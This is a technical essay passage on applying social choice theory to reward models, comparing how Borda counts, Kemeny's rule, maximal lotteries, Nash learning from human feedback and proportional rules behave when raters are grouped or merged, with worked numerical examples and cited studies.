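PluriHarms may be the most useful starting point. Ghafouri and colleagues studied seven pairs of similar prompts, and raters scored both prompts in 673 of 700 possible cases. If coverage is similar elsewhere, a researcher could rank three or more prompts by harmfulness for almost every rater and count the rankings with and without grouping the raters. This would test the mechanism on safety judgments, but not on responses used to train a reward model.

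A small study of responses could use nine raters, three responses per prompt and 200 prompts. Having each rater compare every pair would take 5,400 judgments and cost at least $5,400, based on Lambert's minimum of $1 per judgment. If grouping changed the winner for 5% of prompts, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Repeating some comparisons on another day would help separate stable preferences from temporary ones.

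The study would also need a baseline, because dividing nine raters into three groups of three reverses any given contest 10.5% of the time even if the raters choose at random. For each prompt, the researcher could compare the language groups with all 280 ways of dividing the raters into three groups of three. If the language groups changed the result more often than most other divisions did, raters who share a language would probably share relevant preferences too.

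To measure the effect of grouping raters, the pooled and grouped counts must use the same rule. Comparing a pooled Bradley-Terry fit with a majority vote between groups would mix the effect of grouping with the effect of changing the rule, because the fit can rank another option above a majority's favourite even without groups. A researcher could use Borda for both counts, or head-to-head majorities for both, and test the effect of changing the rule separately.

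## Rules that withstand regrouping, and what they cost

A developer can make the grouping of raters irrelevant by having each group report numbers to add up, instead of only a winner or a ranking. The sum is the same however the raters are divided.

### Totals instead of rankings

In the earlier example of nine raters, two rank ABC, two BCA, two CAB and three BAC. B wins the direct count, but the three group rankings form a cycle when raters with identical rankings stay together. The table shows each group's Borda totals and head-to-head counts under that grouping.

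| Group | A's points | B's points | C's points | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, ABC, BAC | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2–1 | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| BCA, BCA, BAC | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0–3 | 3–0 | 1–2 |
| CAB, CAB, BAC | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2–1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Sum | 9 | 12 | 6 | 4–5 | 7–2 | 5–4 |

The last row is the direct count, and all 280 ways of dividing the raters into threes give the same row.

For ten responses, a Borda count needs ten totals from each group, while minimax or a Bradley-Terry fit needs the counts for all 45 pairs. Sites can train a neural reward model together in the same way. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so each site can calculate the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters) for its own comparisons. If the server adds these gradients before every update, it trains the same model as it would on the pooled data. This no longer holds if the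 sites train separately for a while and then average their networks.

This is consistent with the theorem by Dindar and colleagues that every scoring rule is exposed to the strong referendum paradox, because in their model each district passes on only a ranking. An example with four raters shows how passing on rankings differs from passing on point totals. Three raters rank the options ABC, one ranks them BCA, and they work in pairs. A wins the direct Borda count with 6 points, against 5 for B and 1 for C. Every pairing puts two ABC raters together and the third with the BCA rater. The matching pair reports ABC, and the mixed pair reports BAC because B leads A there by 3 points to 2. A Borda count of these two reports gives A and B 3 points each, so no pairing reproduces A's outright win. If the pairs send totals instead, A wins, because its two-point lead in the matching pair outweighs B's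 one-point lead in the mixed pair.

Totals reveal more than rankings. In the table, B gets the maximum 6 points from the BCA, BCA, BAC group, so anyone who sees that total knows that every member put B first. Groups can hide their totals by having each pair of groups agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts. These numbers cancel in the sum. But a developer who sees only the sum cannot check whether the groups disagree, or whether uneven assignment has reversed a preference they all share.

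Adding totals also weights each group by its size. Suppose 8 of 10 raters in one group prefer A to B, and 36 of 90 do in another. B wins by 56 votes to 44. If the groups sent only percentages and the developer took an unweighted average, A would win with 60%, and the result would again depend on the grouping. The developer therefore needs to know the true group sizes, and a group could gain influence by overstating its own. Adding totals doesn't protect small groups, since ten unanimous raters cannot outvote ninety who all disagree with them. A rule that protects small groups, such as maximising the worst-off group's reward, has to depart from the direct count.

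### Merging groups that already agree

Any rule applied to the total counts gives the same result however raters are grouped, whether or not the rule satisfies reinforcement. Reinforcement matters when groups announce their own results, or when a pool of raters grows and the developer wants to know whether an earlier agreement will still hold.

Scoring rules satisfy it because their totals add up. If A has the highest total in two electorates, it also has the highest total when they are merged, and any option that scores below A in either electorate scores below A in the merged one. Condorcet rules lack this property, as the eleven-voter merger showed.

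The drawback is that a scoring rule can reject a Condorcet winner. Most can even elect a Condorcet loser, an option that loses every head-to-head contest. Plurality did so in Borda's example from 1770. The Borda count never does, because an option that loses every contest must have a below-average total. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) shows that Borda is the only scoring rule that can avoid some of the cases where another scoring rule elects a Condorcet loser without adding new ones. A compromise between plurality and Borda therefore cannot improve on plurality in this sense.

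Under Borda, adding an inferior near-copy of one option can reverse the ranking of the original options. This weakness matters more for language models, which easily produce several near-copies of one response. Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, gives an example with seven voters, of whom three rank ABCD, two BCDA and two CDAB. Everyone places D directly below C, so D could be C with one clumsy sentence added. Without D, the Borda totals are 8 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. With D, they are 13 for C, 12 for B, 11 for A and 6 for D.

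Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove that, under a few mild conditions, no rule that simply picks winning options can both keep the shared winners when electorates are merged and ignore near-copies of options. One condition is that when several options tie, adding some single voter can break the tie. This excludes rules that meet both requirements by being indecisive, such as one that returns every option to which no alternative is unanimously preferred. On a contested prompt, that rule could return nearly all the responses.

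### Agreement on a whole ranking

Kemeny's rule chooses a ranking instead of a single winner. It scores each possible ranking by adding up the head-to-head margins of every higher-ranked option over every lower-ranked one. The score for ABC is A's margin over B, plus A's over C, plus B's over C. The ranking with the highest score wins. Equivalently, the rule picks the ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the voters' own rankings.

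A ranking's scores also add up when two electorates merge, so a ranking that wins in both electorates wins in the combined one. The eleven-voter merger shows how a Condorcet rule can have this property. Of the first five voters, three rank ABC and two rank BAC. The other six form the balanced block, in which two rank ACB, two rank CBA and two rank BAC.

| Ranking | First five | Next six | All eleven |
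|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 11 | −2 | 9 |
| ACB | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| BAC | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| BCA | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| CAB | −9 | −2 | −11 |
| CBA | −11 | 2 | −9 |

The first five voters choose ABC, and the other six have a three-way tie between ACB, BAC and CBA. The two groups share no winning ranking, so the merged result, BAC, does not violate reinforcement for rankings. However, A is a winner in both groups, because it comes first in ABC and ACB, and B wins after the merger. Merging groups under Kemeny's rule can therefore change a winner they share, even though it preserves any winning ranking they share.

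Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny's rule is the only one that combines this form of reinforcement with equal treatment of the options and a Condorcet condition for rankings. A reward model has to order all the responses, so its developer may want to protect the whole order. But two groups are much less likely to agree on a complete order of ten responses than on the best one, so the guarantee will seldom apply.

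Kemeny's rule handles Lederer's example better than Borda does, ranking A, B and C in that order with or without D. But near-copies can still change its winner. A beats B by three votes, B beats C by three, and C beats A by one. The rule must override one of these majorities to produce a ranking, and it overrides the narrowest, C's win over A. If the list contains C and three copies of it, keeping A first means overriding four such wins, with margins that total four votes. A's win over B has a margin of only three, so the rule overrides that instead and ranks B first.

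Computation is another difficulty. Ten responses have about 3.6 million possible rankings, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Algorithms can avoid checking them all, but as Lederer notes, finding the winning rankings is intractable in general. The result is also only an order, so it doesn't show how far apart the responses are or where a new one would rank.

### Maximal lotteries

A lottery over the options assigns each a probability. To compare two lotteries, draw an option from each and look at the margin between the two drawn options. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average. Write M(x, y) for x's margin over y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every option y,

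sum over x of [p(x) × M(x, y)] ≥ 0

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a lottery exists, because the margins define a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. In a three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the nine-voter cycle of four ABC, three BCA and two CAB, the margins are 3 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 1 for C over A. The lottery therefore gives A 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9. On average, it ties with each option.

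Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, require population-consistency, meaning that a lottery chosen by each of two electorates is also chosen by their union. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because merging two electorates adds their margins, so if the sums above are at least zero in both electorates, they are also at least zero in the merged one.

The balanced block does not violate population-consistency. All three of its margins are 2, so its lottery gives each option probability one third. The first five voters have A as their Condorcet winner, so their lottery gives A probability 1. Because the two lotteries differ, population-consistency allows the merged electorate to elect B. A rule that returns a set of winners, however, has to report the block as a tie between A, B and C, so A is a winner in both electorates.

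Maximal lotteries do not quite satisfy the strict form of reinforcement, which requires the merged electorate to choose only the lotteries that both groups choose. If three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB join three voters with the reverse rankings, each group's only maximal lottery gives every option a one-third chance. But every margin in the merged electorate is zero, so every lottery is maximal, including the one that picks A with certainty. Such ties are rare, and Brandl and Brandt point out that there is always exactly one maximal lottery when the number of voters is odd.

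Adding a near-copy of one option also leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged. In Lederer's example, the lottery gives A 3/7, B 1/7 and C 3/7, and these probabilities stay the same when D, a near-copy of C, is added. If raters disagreed about which copy was better, C and D would divide the 3/7 in the proportions that a lottery between them alone would give. Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule with both this property and population-consistency. They justify requiring both partly as a defence against a planner who divides the electorate strategically or adds similar options. They prove this for electorates described by percentages of voters. Brandl and Brandt extend the proof to finite electorates, but still assume an unlimited supply of possible options.

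Population-consistency is only a partial defence against strategic division, because it applies only when the groups choose the same lottery. In the grouping of nine raters that elected A, two groups had A as their Condorcet winner and one had B. A developer who averaged the three group lotteries would give A a probability of two thirds, although counting all nine raters together gives B a probability of 1. Groups therefore still have to send their head-to-head counts.

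### Nash learning and random answers

A language model is a kind of lottery, since it samples its answer to a prompt from a probability distribution. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains that distribution using a model that takes two responses and predicts how often raters prefer one to the other, in place of the usual reward model. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate against any competing policy. A win rate above 50% is a positive margin, so this is the game that defines a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the two solutions are the same, even if some raters are indifferent, as long as those raters choose at random.

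They tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which they trained on 2,048 simulated comparisons and then asked to name a favourite colour. When three of the five people ranked blue first and two ranked red first, RLHF produced red almost every time, while a self-play method from the NLHF family produced blue. When the preferences of three equally common types of rater formed a cycle, the self-play method produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. The experiment confirms the theory under the easiest conditions, with three one-word answers and programmed raters. With real responses, the preference model must predict most comparisons from the text, and uneven assignment of raters can distort its predictions as it does a reward model's.

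Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would regard choosing the US president by lottery as a failure of democracy. They think lotteries are more suitable for frequent, low-stakes choices, such as where colleagues have lunch, because the luck evens out. They also note that maximal lotteries randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner, and that in simulations with up to 30 options, fewer than four options on average had a positive probability of being chosen.

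For the developer, a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times is like the lunch choice, but the answers don't even out for a user who asks only once. Two people who ask the same question about a contested matter could get opposite answers, and neither would know that the raters had disagreed.

Maximal lotteries can also lower an option's probability when a rater ranks it higher. Suppose four raters rank ABC, three BCA, three CAB and one BAC. The lottery is the same as in the nine-voter cycle, with A at 56% and C at 33%. If the BAC rater moves A into first place, A's margin over B rises from 3 to 5. C's share grows with that margin, so A falls to 45% and C, which this rater ranks last, rises to 45%.

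A maximal lottery randomises only when majority preferences form a cycle, so it doesn't necessarily reflect how divided the raters are. If 50.1% prefer A to B, it gives A every time, and a small change in the pool of raters can switch every answer to B.

### Axioms for reward models

Dai and Fleisig adapt reinforcement to reward models, using the same kind of threshold, ε, as in their Condorcet requirement. If the model fitted to each sufficiently large subset of raters scores A above B by more than ε, the model fitted to all raters should do so too. Taken literally, this condition always holds, because the full set of raters is one of those subsets. If the condition instead applies to the groups in a particular division of the raters, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit can violate it, as in the earlier example of uneven assignment.

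A reward model can contradict a preference that every rater shares, even when raters are assigned evenly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features, and assumes that each rater also judges by such a sum, with weights of their own. It tests two requirements. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking, and some set of weights produces that ranking, the fitted rewards follow it. Any method that fits the weights by minimising a standard convex loss, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can violate both.

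A small version of their construction needs four responses and three raters. Raters 1 and 2 judge responses by the sum of their two features, while rater 3 prefers as little of feature 1 as possible. Each rater judges every pair of responses once.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to raters 1 and 2 | Value to rater 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.87 |
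| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three raters prefer D to C, but D gets the lower reward. The fit gives feature 1 a weight of 0.33 and feature 2 a weight of 0.21, mostly to account for the disputed comparisons with A and B, where the responses differ a lot. Those weights put C and D, which differ only slightly, in the wrong order. If each response could have any score, D would score higher than C because it wins more comparisons.

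The reversal here is very small and would fall within a threshold like Dai and Fleisig's ε. The theorem still shows that a pooled fit can contradict a preference shared by every group and every rater.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both requirements. It is limited to rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect unanimous preferences, and among these it favours the ones that put the responses with the most head-to-head wins at the top. However, developers cannot obtain it by minimising an ordinary loss, the way they now train reward models. When the features are rich enough to allow every ranking, the rule is also a Condorcet rule, so it cannot satisfy reinforcement for winners.

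Making the reward model more flexible does not guarantee unanimity. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. They show that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and suitable limits on its parameters. Their polynomial example needs 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10, so the failure becomes harder to construct as the degree rises.

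An idealised dataset restores unanimity for weighted sums if the compared responses differ equally often in every direction of the feature space and always by the same distance. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the weights fitted to such data point in the same direction as the sum of the raters' own weights, after scaling each rater's weights to the same length. If every rater prefers D to C, the summed weights also score D higher. In the four-response example, they would give feature 2 more than three times the weight of feature 1 and put D ahead. Merging two groups that both prefer D preserves that preference, because adding their sums gives weights that still score D above C.

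The symmetrical fit can still overrule a majority. Suppose two raters care only about feature 1 and a third cares only about feature 2. The fit then gives feature 1 twice the weight of feature 2. A response that is one unit worse on feature 1 but three units better on feature 2 gets the higher reward, even though two of the three raters prefer the other response. Like Borda, the fit allows groups to be merged safely but can violate majority rule. Real comparisons are also far from symmetrical, so a developer would have to select or reweight them, and the theorem does not establish how symmetrical they need to be.

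Better features cannot reduce a reward model's error on majority cycles. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error is the sum of the two errors they measured, one from merging different responses and one from incompatible preferences. In their example, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. With a representation that does not distinguish A from C, the model predicts 50% for each pair, and all of the error comes from merging responses. Adding a second feature separates all three responses, but their best scores are equal, so the model still predicts 50%. The total error is still about 0.057 per comparison, but all of it now comes from incompatible preferences.

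### Answers in proportion to support

The rules so far are designed to find the collective choice. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead aim for each response to appear roughly as often as raters rank it first. Let w(A) be the share of raters whose favourite is A, and π(A) the probability that the policy outputs A. A policy achieves population-proportional alignment at level α if π(A) is at least α × w(A) for every response A.

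Random dictatorship picks a rater at random and chooses that person's favourite, which gives perfect proportionality (α = 1). It withstands regrouping even if the groups send only their own lotteries and sizes, because the average of the lotteries, weighted by group size, is always the overall share of first places. But pairwise comparisons don't reveal first places. For example, one ABC rater and one CBA rater produce a tie on every pair, and so do one BAC rater and one CAB rater, but A is somebody's favourite only in the first case.

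Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on w(A). Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to each rival, so w(A) cannot exceed A's lowest head-to-head share. Their rule gives each response a probability proportional to its limit. For the nine raters at the start of this section, the rule works out as follows.

| Response | Lowest head-to-head share | Probability | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|---|
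| A | 4/9 | 36% | 22% |
| B | 5/9 | 45% | 56% |
| C | 2/9 | 18% | 22% |

The limits add up to 11/9, so α is at least 9/11, or about 82%. The developer can calculate this without knowing any rater's first choice. B appears less than half the time, even though it clearly wins the direct count.

A rule that guarantees a positive α cannot always give a Condorcet winner probability 1, because other responses may also have supporters. Kim and colleagues add a parameter, β, that shifts probability towards responses with higher limits. At β = 0 the rule above is unchanged, and as β grows it approaches minimax.

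Researchers tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate is the chance that a random person prefers the film the policy picks to a random film.

| Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule, β = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional rule, large β | 77.8% | 0 |

Under the proportional rule with β = 1, a group also gained less by misreporting its preferences. Misreporting raised the probability of the group's favourite by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 under NLHF and 6.1 under RLHF.

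The results with language models are weaker. When Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the simulated preferences of 1,000 people among ten colours, α reached only 0.09 at β = 0, so at least one colour appeared at less than a tenth of its fair rate. On a set of general prompts where raters differed in the level of expertise they wanted, the rule scored 0.14 and DPO, which doesn't aim at proportionality, scored 0.13. A GPT-4.1 classifier estimated the shares in that test, and the researchers say its noise obscures the effect.

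The rule needs only head-to-head counts, so groups can pass those on and the result is the same however the raters are divided. But it fails population-consistency, because merging two groups with the same result can change that result. For example, one group of six raters might have three who rank the options ACB, two BAC and one CBA, while another six have three ABC, two BCA and one CAB. In each group, the rule gives A 50%, B 33% and C 17%, which exactly match the shares of first places. From the pooled counts, it gives A 44%, B 31% and C 25%. Merging makes the answer less accurate because the pooled counts contain less information about who ranks what first.

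Near-copies can distort it too. In Lederer's example, C gets 29% without D. If D is added as a near-copy of C that three of the seven raters slightly prefer to C, C and D get 22% each.

Whether proportional answers are desirable depends on the question. If 30% of raters prefer a wrong drug dose, giving it to 30% of users would be indefensible. For a request like a film recommendation, sometimes showing a minority's favourite does little harm and keeps that minority's preferences represented in the output.
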